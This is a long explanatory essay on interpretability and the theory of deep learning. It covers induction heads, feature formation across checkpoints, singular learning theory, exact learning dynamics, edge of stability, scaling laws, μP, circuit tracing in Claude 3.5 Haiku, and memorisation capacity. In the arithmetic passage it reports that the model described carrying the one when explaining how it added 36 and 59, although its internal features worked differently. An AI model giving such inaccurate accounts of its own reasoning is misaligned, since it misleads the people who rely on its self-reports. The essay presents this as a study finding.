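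In one of Saphra's examples, some language models have similar representations, or patterns of internal activity, for words that are closely linked in the grammar of a sentence. This could be because the model organises sentences into phrases within phrases, or because words in the same phrase tend to occur together. "Football" and "match" might have similar representations because they are often neighbours, whatever their grammatical relation. Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more believable because, during training, models learn short-range patterns early and learn longer ones more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases.

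Saphra also warns that a network may contain vestigial features, which formed early in training and have since lost their function, like the human tailbone. This can happen because a weight that no longer affects the score has a slope of zero, so plain gradient descent leaves it unchanged. In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she gives the example of image classifiers in which some units respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. The networks performed better when researchers intervened during training to prevent such units from forming, even though the units look essential.

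This experiment shows that a network can do the task without selective units, but a network that has them may still use them. If parents kept a right-handed child from using her right hand, she would probably learn to write with her left, but that wouldn't mean right-handed adults write with their left hands. To find out what a particular network uses, researchers have to interfere with that network.

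Many researchers switch off a unit in the finished network and see which abilities suffer. Saphra says in an interview that the results are easy to misread, because the unit may interact strongly with the rest of the network, and disturbing it could do damage that has little to do with its usual role. The history of training provides a separate check, since a structure responsible for an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability.

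Saphra's own work on text classifiers shows why the final weights can be ambiguous. Her co-authors had trained classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds, and the finished networks fell into distinct clusters that generalised to new text in different ways. Training can be pictured as moving downhill in a landscape where each place is one setting of all the weights and the height of the ground is the error. A basin is a valley that training may not be able to leave. The researchers suspected that the clusters lay in separate basins, but the worse cluster might have consisted of slow learners that would have joined the better one after more training. They couldn't have told which from the final weights alone. Looking at several checkpoints, they found that networks near the middle of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other networks did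 move to the better cluster.

Saphra concedes that observation is not enough: "Causal claims require interventions." She draws a comparison with the study of antibiotic resistance, in which biologists expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for exposure to happen in nature. She also accepts that researchers can establish simple facts from a finished model, such as that a unit responds to a certain property.

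Saphra, like Richards and colleagues, wants why-explanations, but of a different kind. Richards and colleagues hope to leave out most of the history, as Hamilton did. Saphra wants researchers to consult it, as a biologist would consult fossils to explain the human tailbone. Her method therefore needs a record of what happened in a particular training run, which the objective, learning rule and architecture don't supply.

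### The formation of induction heads

Induction heads are one of the clearest cases of a structure and an ability arising together. An induction head is a kind of attention head, a part of a language model that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose a story contains "Mrs Okafor" and, a page later, "Mrs" again. An induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" by finding the earlier "Mrs" and copying what followed it. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the one before it. The previous-token head marks "Okafor" with "Mrs", and the induction head looks for that mark.

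*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises a 2022 study in which Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in a passage to improve its predictions. Early in training, the earlier text reduced prediction error by less than 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this reduction rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats in every model with more than one layer, whatever the model's size. A reduction of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period.

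A researcher with only the final weights could find the induction heads and switch them off to see whether predictions got worse. Worse predictions would show that the finished model relied on the heads, but not that its in-context learning had jumped just as they appeared. The timing is only a correlation, since anything else that changed during those few billion tokens of training could have caused the jump. The comparison between architectures adds evidence that the heads caused it, because one-layer models didn't make the jump and can't form this kind of induction head, which needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

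### Following features through 32 checkpoints

Induction heads are a single mechanism that researchers already knew how to look for. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tried to follow thousands of features without choosing them in advance. They used two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, and took 32 checkpoints of each, including all 20 available from before step 10,000.

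Ge and colleagues used a crosscoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a list of up to 98,304 features, using only a few at a time. The list is the same for all the checkpoints, but the crosscoder learns separately how much each feature contributes at each checkpoint. If a feature contributes almost nothing before step 1,000 and a lot afterwards, they infer that it formed around then.

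Ge and colleagues found that some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. By then the error had already fallen steeply. They found that in this early period the models were learning how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Someone who saw only the finished model would have no reason to suspect that so much of the improvement came before most of the features existed.

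More complex features tended to come later in training, though the link was modest. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex), and the correlation between these ratings and when the features peaked was 0.31. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token formed at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

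Pythia trained on about 2 million tokens per step, so these dates put most induction features at 20 billion tokens or later, well after the 2.5 to 5 billion at which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Both findings can be true, because a head is a working part of the model and a feature is something its activity encodes. The basic copying mechanism may form early, and more specialised features may then build on it. The answer to when a model learned induction therefore depends on what is measured.

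Ge and colleagues also intervened on features, using tasks such as subject-verb agreement. In "The teachers near the desk are", for example, the verb has to agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, and features that mark the end of an interrupting phrase such as "near the desk" formed later. Different features made the largest contribution at different stages of training. On this task and two others, removing tens of features was enough to disrupt the smaller model's performance, and keeping only tens of features was enough to recover it. This partly meets Saphra's demand for interventions, though the tasks were simple and the models belonged to one family. The final weights would have shown which features the finished model uses, but not that other features contributed more earlier in training.

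### Looking for sudden changes

A history of 98,304 features is still too long for anyone to learn. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues hope to shorten it by focusing on phase transitions, when a network's internal organisation changes abruptly. They compare their approach to the study of embryos, in which biologists explain an adult body by the main steps of its growth. If a few dozen transitions accounted for most of a network's structure, a list of them would be short enough to learn.

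They base this hope on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. It starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights can produce exactly the same outputs. In the bus network, doubling both weights into unit A and halving the weight out of it leaves every estimate unchanged. Fitting a straight line to data usually gives one best line, and more data narrows the search around it. The best settings of a neural network instead form regions, which can have sharp corners and crossings called singularities.

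The theory gives each region a learning coefficient, λ (lambda), which measures how quickly the supply of good settings runs out as one demands a lower error. A low λ means that many settings do almost equally well, and the theory counts such a solution as simple. An ideal learner, which weighs every possible setting by its probability given the data, favours the region with the lowest value of

N × error + λ × log N

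where N is the number of training examples and log is the natural logarithm. Take a simple solution with an error of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a complex one with an error of 0.49 and a λ of 50. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution comes to about 5,092 and the complex one to about 5,361, so the learner favours the simple one. With 100,000 examples, the totals are about 50,115 and 49,576, and the preference has reversed. The switch happens at around 43,000 examples, and it is a phase transition in the theory's sense.

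In real training, however, gradient descent adjusts one set of weights step by step, without evaluating every possible setting. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that most of the abrupt changes in training are still transitions of the kind the theory describes, because both depend on the shape of the same landscape. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who finds the programme promising, considers the unproven connection between the theory and gradient descent one of the theory's two main gaps. The other is that the theory doesn't yet explain what distinguishes neural network architectures from other systems with singularities.

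There is some early evidence that the learning coefficient is useful. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the proposal, reports that in very small networks built to study how features share units, it showed that a transition was under way before the training or test error did. Researchers could use such a measure to choose which checkpoints to examine more closely. The final weights give only a single value of the coefficient, which does not show when it changed.

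In a more recent study covered in Kendiukhov's review, researchers tracked the circuits that language models used to recall facts learned through further training. A rough, unstable circuit formed quickly, and after a turning point its layout stayed nearly fixed while the computations within it improved. The middle and deeper layers learned to extract a fact before the shallower layers added to their representation of it. The final weights contain the finished circuit but not the order in which training built it.

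Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their programme could fail in several ways. Sudden changes might be so frequent that listing them simplifies nothing, each might involve most of the network, or together they might not explain the finished model. Most of the important structure might also form gradually. Ge and colleagues' results are a reason to take this last possibility seriously, because some of their features appeared abruptly but others formed slowly, and a list of sudden changes would miss the slow ones.

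## The argument for a mathematical theory of learning

A record of training shows when a network changed, but with the right equations, researchers could predict the change before training began. Simon and colleagues argue that researchers are starting to find such equations. They expect the objective, learning rule and architecture, together with the training data, to yield a quantitative theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe a network's aggregate properties, such as its average error, how fast it learns, and the overall arrangement of its representations and weights.

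Their claim goes further than Lillicrap and Kording's, which was only that people understand the recipe better than its product. The recipe is also longer, because it includes the data and counts the starting weights and learning rate as parts of the learning rule. Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, as physicists can solve the hydrogen atom.
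- Networks often become easier to describe as their size approaches infinity, as gases do.
- Some measurements on real networks follow short formulas, as the planets followed Kepler's laws before Newton explained them.
- Theorists can separate the effects of training settings. For example, doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples per step often leaves the course of training nearly unchanged.
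- Networks with different designs and data have a lot in common, including similar representations.

They want the theory to start from the equations of training and make numerical predictions that experiments could refute. It should describe training, representations and final weights together, simply enough to give insight. They also want it to reduce trial and error, guide the choice of data and support safety work, with explicit limits on where it applies.

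### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows how such a theory works has one input, one intermediate unit and one output. It doesn't have the bus network's cut-off at zero, so its output is w₂ × w₁ × x. Suppose the bus company wants to know how many minutes each extra unit of distance adds, and the true answer is s. The network is right when the product u = w₁w₂ equals s. If the company chooses a unit of distance that makes the average of x² equal to 1, and scores the network by half the squared error, the average score is ½(s − u)².

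The slope of this score is −w₂(s − u) for the first weight and −w₁(s − u) for the second. If the steps of gradient descent are small, we can treat the movement of the weights as continuous:

τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − u)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − u)

Here t counts training steps, and τ (tau) is 1 divided by the learning rate. The product of the weights therefore changes as

τ du/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − u)

If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, so w₁² and w₂² are both u, and

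τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The same kind of equation describes an infection spreading through a town. The infection spreads slowly at first because few people carry it, and slowly at the end because few are left to catch it. In the network, each weight's slope is proportional to the other weight, so when both are near zero, neither changes much.

To solve the equation, we move everything containing u to one side and use the fact that 1/[u(s − u)] = (1/s)[1/u + 1/(s − u)]. Integrating from the starting value u₀ gives

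ln[u/(s − u)] − ln[u₀/(s − u₀)] = 2st/τ

The network is halfway when u = s/2. The first logarithm is then zero, which leaves

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

Let both weights start at 0.1, so that u₀ = 0.01. If s is 3, the network gets halfway at (τ/6) ln 299, or about 0.95τ. If s is 1, it gets halfway at (τ/2) ln 99, or about 2.30τ. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is roughly 95 steps and 230 steps. Rearranging the solution gives the whole course of learning:

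u = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)]

| Time | Share learned, s = 3 | Share learned, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 6% | 3% |
| τ | 57% | 7% |
| 1.5τ | 96% | 17% |
| 2τ | Over 99% | 36% |
| 3τ | Over 99% | 80% |

Now suppose the company uses one pair of weights for distance and a separate pair for the number of stops. Distance has a true effect of 3, the number of stops has a true effect of 1, and the two inputs vary independently. If the company stops training at τ, the network will have learned more than half of the effect of distance and almost none of the effect of stops. With a single weight for each input, starting near zero, it would have learned both effects at the same rate, and half of each by 0.69τ. Both designs can represent the same rules, so this difference comes from the architecture.

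Under these equations, training also never changes w₁² − w₂², because w₁² and w₂² both change at the rate 2w₁w₂(s − u)/τ. If s is 3 and both weights start at 0.1, the difference is zero, and both finish at √3, or about 1.73. If they start at about 2.83 and 0 instead, the difference is 8, so they must finish at 3 and 1. Both trained networks multiply their input by 3, so someone who saw only their outputs couldn't tell them apart.

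The difference is conserved because doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the network's output unchanged, which is the same kind of symmetry as in the bus network. Simon and colleagues report that such symmetries also give conserved quantities in networks with cut-offs. These quantities stay exactly fixed only when the training steps are infinitely small. In ordinary training, they drift in predictable ways.

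### Learning the strongest patterns first

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) extended this calculation to deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no cut-offs. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the relation between a network's inputs and outputs into separate components, each with its own strength. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights line up with the components, each component follows the two-weight equation with its own value of s. Stronger components are learned first, and the time to learn each one is inversely proportional to its strength, up to a logarithmic factor.

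They also worked out where training ends. If the network has fewer intermediate units than there are components, it keeps the strongest components and loses the rest. Every slope is also zero at some other settings of the weights, but these are unstable, so training does not normally end there. The data and the number of units therefore determine the function the trained network computes, and the starting weights determine which of many equivalent sets of weights computes it.

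In practice, starting weights are random and do not line up with the components. Saxe and colleagues tested the equation on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated by a branching family tree. The equation closely matched linear networks that started from small random weights. It was also a reasonable approximation for a network whose units apply an S-shaped function, though they warned that this probably depends on the task.

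A linear network can only multiply and add, so it could not learn to recognise cats in photographs. The calculation is still useful for studying real networks because it shows that a long plateau followed by rapid improvement can come from equations that never change. A sudden jump during training is therefore not enough to show that the network has switched to a new method.

### Lazy networks and networks that learn features

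The two starting points above also lead to different changes in the intermediate unit. When both weights start at 0.1, the first grows to 1.73, so the unit's activation for a given input grows seventeenfold. When they start at 2.83 and 0, the first grows only to 3, and nearly all the learning happens in the second. This network also gets halfway through learning in about a tenth of the time the first network takes, without a plateau.

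Theorists call a network lazy if its weights and internal activations barely change during training. If the activations change substantially, the network is in the rich, or feature-learning, regime. A very wide network can be lazy and still learn a great deal, because many tiny changes add up. Suppose 10,000 units feed one output, and the network divides each unit's contribution by 100, the square root of the width. If every contribution rises by 0.01, the output rises by 10,000 × 0.01/100 = 1. If the network divides by the full width instead, every contribution has to rise by 1 to have the same effect, so the units must change substantially.

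Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which scaling a network's output determines whether its training is lazy or rich. They trained a network of 200 units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, training was rich, and the units' weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30, training was lazy, and the error still fell but the weights hardly moved.

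Theorists can accurately predict a lazy network's average error on new data because its output is almost linear in its weights. These predictions are often too pessimistic for ordinary networks, which learn from fewer examples by changing their internal representations. The mathematics of this kind of learning, called the rich regime, is harder and remains incomplete for realistic networks.

### Why curvature settles near a fixed value

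Some of the evidence comes from real networks instead of simplified ones. In the picture of training as walking downhill, the sharpness of the landscape is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. To see how sharpness limits the learning rate, take a valley whose height is ½ax², where a is the curvature. The slope at x is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

new x = x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

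The walker approaches the bottom only if the multiplier 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature a must be less than 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) give the example of a curvature of 20 in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. With a learning rate of 0.09, the multiplier is −0.8, so the walker overshoots the bottom at each step but ends up closer to it. With a learning rate of 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, and each overshoot is larger than the last. After ten steps, a walker who started 1 unit from the bottom is 0.11 units away in the first case and 6.2 in the second.

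Cohen and colleagues then measured sharpness in real networks, using all the training examples at every step. They found that it tended to rise until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. In one network with a learning rate of 0.01, it rose to 200. The weights began to swing back and forth in the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the error spiked. In the simple valley above, the swings would have grown forever, but here the error started falling again, though unevenly. In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after sharpness had settled. Sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only near the new limit of 300.

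In the two-weight network, a large step can lead to a flatter solution. Where the error is zero, the sharpness is w₁² + w₂², which is 6 when both weights are 1.73 and 10 when they are 3 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.25, the sharpness limit is 8, so the network can settle at the first solution but not the second. If the weights start at 2.83 and 0, their product jumps to 6, falls back to about 0, and then approaches 3. The weights end near 1.81 and 1.66, where the sharpness is about 6. The small-step calculation predicted 3 and 1, so the learning rate has changed the final weights as well as the speed of training.

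*Self-Stabilization* (2022) gave a more general account of this effect. According to Simon and colleagues, it shows how swings in a steep direction push the weights towards flatter parts of the landscape, and its predictions closely match experiments.

Researchers know less about why sharpness rises. They have proved that it rises in deep linear networks. In the two-weight network with equal small weights and s = 3, it dips from about 3 to 1.5 and then climbs to 6. Real networks often show a similar early dip and long rise, but Simon and colleagues say that there is still no quantitative explanation for them. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, a September 2026 preprint, says that earlier work assumed the rise without defining its mechanism.

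Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, claims to explain why training must approach the limit from any starting point. The proof starts from a formula for the change in error at each step. The error falls if the curvature along the step is below 2/η and rises if it is above. Because the error can fall only so far in total, the curvature must average close to 2/η if training keeps taking sizeable steps. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the steps staying sizeable. Training that settled quickly in a flat valley would satisfy the same formula without nearing the limit. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the curvature keeps rising in real training.

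The 2/η law holds when a network is trained on all the examples at every step, which engineers rarely do with large networks. Cohen and colleagues found that with small random batches, sharpness does not level off at any one value, although it still depends on the learning rate and batch size. Researchers are still working out what replaces the law for the procedures in common use.

### Neural collapse

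Researchers have found another regularity in classifiers, which they call neural collapse. Simon and colleagues report that after long enough training, the last layer before the output gives nearly the same representation to every training image in a category. Images of cats cluster around one point and images of dogs around another. The points for different categories are equally far from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three categories or a regular tetrahedron for four.

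The angles follow from the symmetry. Draw an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the arrangement to each of C points. The arrows add up to zero. If c is the cosine of the angle between any two of them, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c, which must also be zero, so

c = −1/(C − 1)

Three categories give angles of 120 degrees, and ten give about 96 degrees, whatever the images show. Later theoretical work explained that training favours this arrangement because it is the one that minimises cross-entropy, the usual objective for classifiers, plus a small penalty on large weights.

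Theorists have therefore derived the end point from the objective, but we learn very little from the derivation about how a particular classifier works. In the last layer of a fully collapsed network that sorts cats, dogs and lorries, cats are as far from dogs as from lorries. The earlier layers have distinguished the three classes, and we cannot tell how from the geometry of the last layer.

### Scaling laws and their exponents

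For language models, the most useful regularity is that error on new text falls smoothly as developers increase the computation, the data or the number of weights. Simon and colleagues call these relations neural scaling laws. Each is a power law, meaning that multiplying the amount of data by ten, for example, always divides the error by the same factor, which the exponent determines. If the exponent were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data. Developers can measure the exponent on small models and use it to estimate how well a larger one will do.

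Nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponents of realistic networks in advance. The equation for deep linear networks suggests one way they might arise. Suppose a task has components of strength 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If we ignore the logarithm, the tenth component takes ten times as long to learn as the first. Each unlearned component adds the square of its strength to the error, so after ten components the remaining error is 1/11² + 1/12² + …, or about 0.095. After a hundred components it is about 0.01. Training for ten times as long therefore divides the error by about ten. If the strengths were 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the same extra training would divide it by about thirty.

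In this example, the exponent depends on how quickly the strengths fall, which is a property of the data. To use the same method for a language model, someone would need to know the components of written language and how strong each one is. Simon and colleagues list several competing explanations of the real exponents and think the architecture and learning rule may matter as well as the data.

*thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher who works on such theories, argues that predicting a scaling law's exponent would be an important test, because that one number depends on the data, the architecture and the training procedure. A theory that predicted it correctly for many different datasets would be hard to dismiss as an after-the-fact explanation. Until then, scaling laws let people predict a network's average error without explaining why it has that value.

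### Carrying a learning rate from small networks to large ones

The clearest practical success so far is a method for choosing learning rates. Developers can try dozens of values on a small network, but can't afford to on one that costs millions of dollars to train. When networks are set up in the usual way, the best learning rate falls as they get wider, so a value that works on a narrow network may ruin training on a wide one.

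The problem appears if we place many copies of the two-weight network side by side and add their outputs. If the squares of the two weights in each pair add up to 0.2, a network of 100 pairs with zero error has a sharpness of 20, and training is stable only for learning rates below 0.1. A network of 1,000 pairs has a sharpness of 200, which lowers the limit to 0.01. A learning rate of 0.05 would therefore work for the narrow network but fail for the wide one.

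Greg Yang and his colleagues worked out how a network's starting weights and learning rates should change with its width. Simon and colleagues explain that each learning rate takes the form η₀ × widthᶜ, where developers find η₀ by trial and the theory gives c. Most careless choices of the exponents make training unstable or ineffective as the width grows. The workable choices produce either lazy networks or networks that learn features, and Yang's method, μP, is the choice that keeps features changing. In tests on language models of different widths, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant under μP.

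The theory concerns infinitely wide networks, so it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use. For it to do so, the best learning rate has to stabilize quickly as width increases, and researchers can only partly explain why it does. Developers also still have to find η₀ by experiment. Even so, this was a prediction about networks that nobody had trained yet, and tests confirmed it.

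### Whether a network is like a gas

Lillicrap and Kording argued in 2019 that the comparison with physics is misleading. Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but its temperature and pressure are enough for accurate predictions. Some neuroscientists hope for a similar summary of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording objected that the atoms are alike and interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each brain cell may be unique and its memory may go back to the animal's birth.

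Their point also applies to a trained network. Before training, the units in a layer differ only by chance. After training, one may respond to pointed ears and another to wheels, and swapping their incoming weights would impair the network.

However, a group can behave predictably even if its members differ and are affected by their pasts. A life insurer can estimate how many of its 70-year-old customers will die next year, although each has a unique body and a long medical history. Scaling laws similarly predict a network's average error but not its answer in a particular case.

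In very wide networks, theorists can sometimes go further and derive the units' collective behaviour. They describe how many units have each combination of weights, and calculate how this distribution changes during training. The distribution can record what training has done to the units, so the theory does not require the effects of earlier training to disappear. This summary is useful only if many units have similar roles. If every unit had a different role, describing the distribution would take as long as listing the units.

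Simon and colleagues say that many theorists believe practical networks are noisy approximations to infinitely large ones, just as a weather model with a fine grid approximates continuous air. They call this the Discretization Hypothesis and admit that nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. They say it would be refuted by evidence that being finite gives networks a general benefit they could get in no other way.

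The two sides disagree less than their comparisons with physics suggest. Lillicrap and Kording deny that a short summary could replace the network, and Simon and colleagues do not offer such a summary. A hospital could use Simon and colleagues' theory to predict roughly how many X-rays a new network will misread after training on twice as many examples, and Lillicrap and Kording's argument gives no reason to think such a prediction is impossible.

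### Objections and replies

Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, that many more people now work on the problem, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. These are good reasons to keep trying, but they don't show that the attempt will succeed.

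Another objection is that networks simple enough to solve are too primitive to reveal much about language models. Simon and colleagues accept that a full theory of language models is a long way off, but reply that theories of small parts can be useful before then. The method for transferring learning rates supports this reply. Simon and colleagues also address the worry that AI systems will understand themselves before people understand them. They expect people to work alongside such systems for some time, and argue that anyone who wants to oversee the systems will need a theory people can follow.

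*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, argues that the evidence for the theory's usefulness is weak. It says theorists have mostly explained results that experimenters already knew, and reports that engineers have said the theory hasn't helped them with large language models. The review treats μP as the main exception, but adds that people could have found the method by experiment or from toy models. The side-by-side pairs above partly support this last point. They show why the learning rate must depend on width, but not which of the workable choices keeps a deep network learning features.

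A few days later, the reviewer partly relented in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After reading more work on infinitely wide networks, the reviewer concluded that μP came out of years of cumulative research that had made predictions later confirmed in practice. The reviewer still thought it far from established that any theory would explain why large networks perform well on new examples, why particular architectures work, or which features a network learns.

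One reader of the original review concluded instead that sophisticated theories of training have struggled with language models because most of what needs explaining is in the data. The reviewer replied that a learner's inductive bias, its preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, also matters, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues also want a theory of both data and inductive bias. The theory of data is less developed, and *thoughts on learning mechanics*, though sympathetic to the programme, says its author has yet to find a satisfying one.

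The review's most basic objection is that learning mechanics cannot find the method a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit. They compare their theory to physics, and compare mechanistic interpretability, which explains trained networks by finding their features and circuits, to biology.

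## The argument for describing the trained network itself

Interpretability researchers were comparing their work to biology years before Simon and colleagues did. In a rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic compared training to an alien evolution and interpretability researchers to early anatomists doing the first dissections. He warned readers to be very skeptical of most of the note's analogies. Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) kept the central one, that gradient descent is simple but produces complex structure, as evolution does.

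Natural selection explains why animals have livers, since an animal that can neutralise the poisons in its food leaves more descendants. That explanation doesn't help a doctor whose patient has swallowed thirty paracetamol tablets. She needs to know that the liver turns part of each dose into a poison, which it neutralises with a substance called glutathione, and that an overdose uses up the glutathione. She can then give acetylcysteine, which the liver uses to make more glutathione. Researchers learned this by studying livers, and they couldn't have worked it out from the theory of natural selection.

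Olah and his colleagues think the same is true of neural networks. Knowing that a language model learned to predict the next token roughly explains why it tends to answer correctly. But several mechanisms could produce the same answers, and knowing the training recipe isn't enough to tell which one the model uses.

### How a language model finds the capital of Texas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Its individual units are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units, so the concepts have to share units.

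To get around this, they trained a second network, similar to Ge and colleagues' crosscoder, to imitate most of the model's units using 30 million features. They labelled features by reading the passages that activated them. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, dropped the weak contributions, and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

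One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The main steps were:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital.
3. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activate features that favour "Austin".
4. Those features raise the probability of the token "Austin".

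The model might instead have memorised a similar sentence, without using Texas as a step. To check, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model. The Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave words that weren't capitals. Then they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

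For this prompt, the researchers could describe the mechanism in a sentence, predict what a change would do, and make the change. But the description is incomplete, because the model also uses a shortcut, with connections that run directly from Dallas to Austin, alongside the two-step route. The experiments also don't show that the model answers every question about capitals this way.

The model's method of adding 36 and 59 is harder to guess. One group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which would also have satisfied the training objective.

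Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. Describing one small part of the network therefore helped to explain behaviour in settings that the researchers hadn't had in mind when they found that part.

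### How much eight billion weights can store

Lillicrap and Kording expected trained networks to be hard to describe because the networks hold so much information about the world. To measure how much a network can hold, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small language models on random sequences of tokens (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). These sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

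Suppose there are 1,024 possible tokens, all equally likely. Identifying one takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4, someone who has the model needs only 2 more bits, so the model has stored the other 8. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over larger and larger datasets until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra digits held no additional data.

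At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could store

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

or 3.6 gigabytes. If TorchTitan's 9,000 lines of training code average 40 characters, at 8 bits per character, they come to 2.88 million bits. The model could therefore hold about 10,000 times as much information as the code that trained it.

The 3.6 figure comes from models with at most 6.9 million weights, so applying it to 8 billion is a long extrapolation. The figure also depends on what the models memorise. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found 2 bits per weight using invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 using random labels.

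| Estimate | Material memorised | Bits per weight | Capacity of 8 billion weights | Multiple of the training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits | 10,000 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Invented facts | 2 | 16 billion bits | 5,600 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 | 6.4 billion bits | 2,200 |

Lillicrap and Kording suggested that researchers might look for a proof that no one can meaningfully understand a trained network. Something close to this is easy to prove for a network that has memorised random data. A page of 3,000 characters holds 24,000 bits, so there are at most 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ different one-page descriptions. A network that can store 28.8 billion bits could hold any of 2²⁸⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different datasets. So nearly all of these datasets have no exact one-page description, and a full account of one would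 typically fill 1.2 million pages.

But language models don't train on random data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even with the full 28.8 billion bits of capacity, it would have about one bit for every 520 tokens, so it couldn't have memorised more than a small part of its training text. Most of its skill must come from patterns that hold across many documents, such as the rule about numbers ending in 6 and 9. In experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual examples until they reached capacity, then began to rely on general patterns instead.

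The storage figures only partly support Lillicrap and Kording's premise. They make it very unlikely that a page or a chapter could replace the network, but they also show that the network must have compressed its training data a great deal. Interpretability researchers hope to find the patterns it used to do so, though a network could contain millions of them.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

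Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own rough judgement on prompts they chose, and it counts prompts rather than mechanisms. They say that even in the successful cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the gaps come from the method. The second network doesn't reproduce the original's activity exactly, and the researchers can't interpret the difference. They also take as given the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between tokens. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small", one crucial step seemed to work by changing those patterns, so the method couldn't show that step.

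Better tools might close these gaps, but they wouldn't necessarily make the description short. Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses. At one line per feature and fifty lines per page, a list of 30 million features would fill 600,000 pages, and describing how the features are connected would take more.

Olah hopes that features will turn out to be organised, so that nobody has to learn them one by one. A database with millions of entries is still understandable if every entry has the same few fields. Image classifiers contain families of features that detect the same shape at different angles, and some language models have units that seem to respond to a particular token in a particular language. Olah reports that this regularity can simplify circuits in the early layers of image classifiers by as much as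 fifty times. A fiftyfold reduction would shorten the 600,000 pages to 12,000, about the length of a large encyclopedia. It is unknown whether language models are this well organised, and Olah says superposition has made such structure much harder to find in them.

### Networks built to be read

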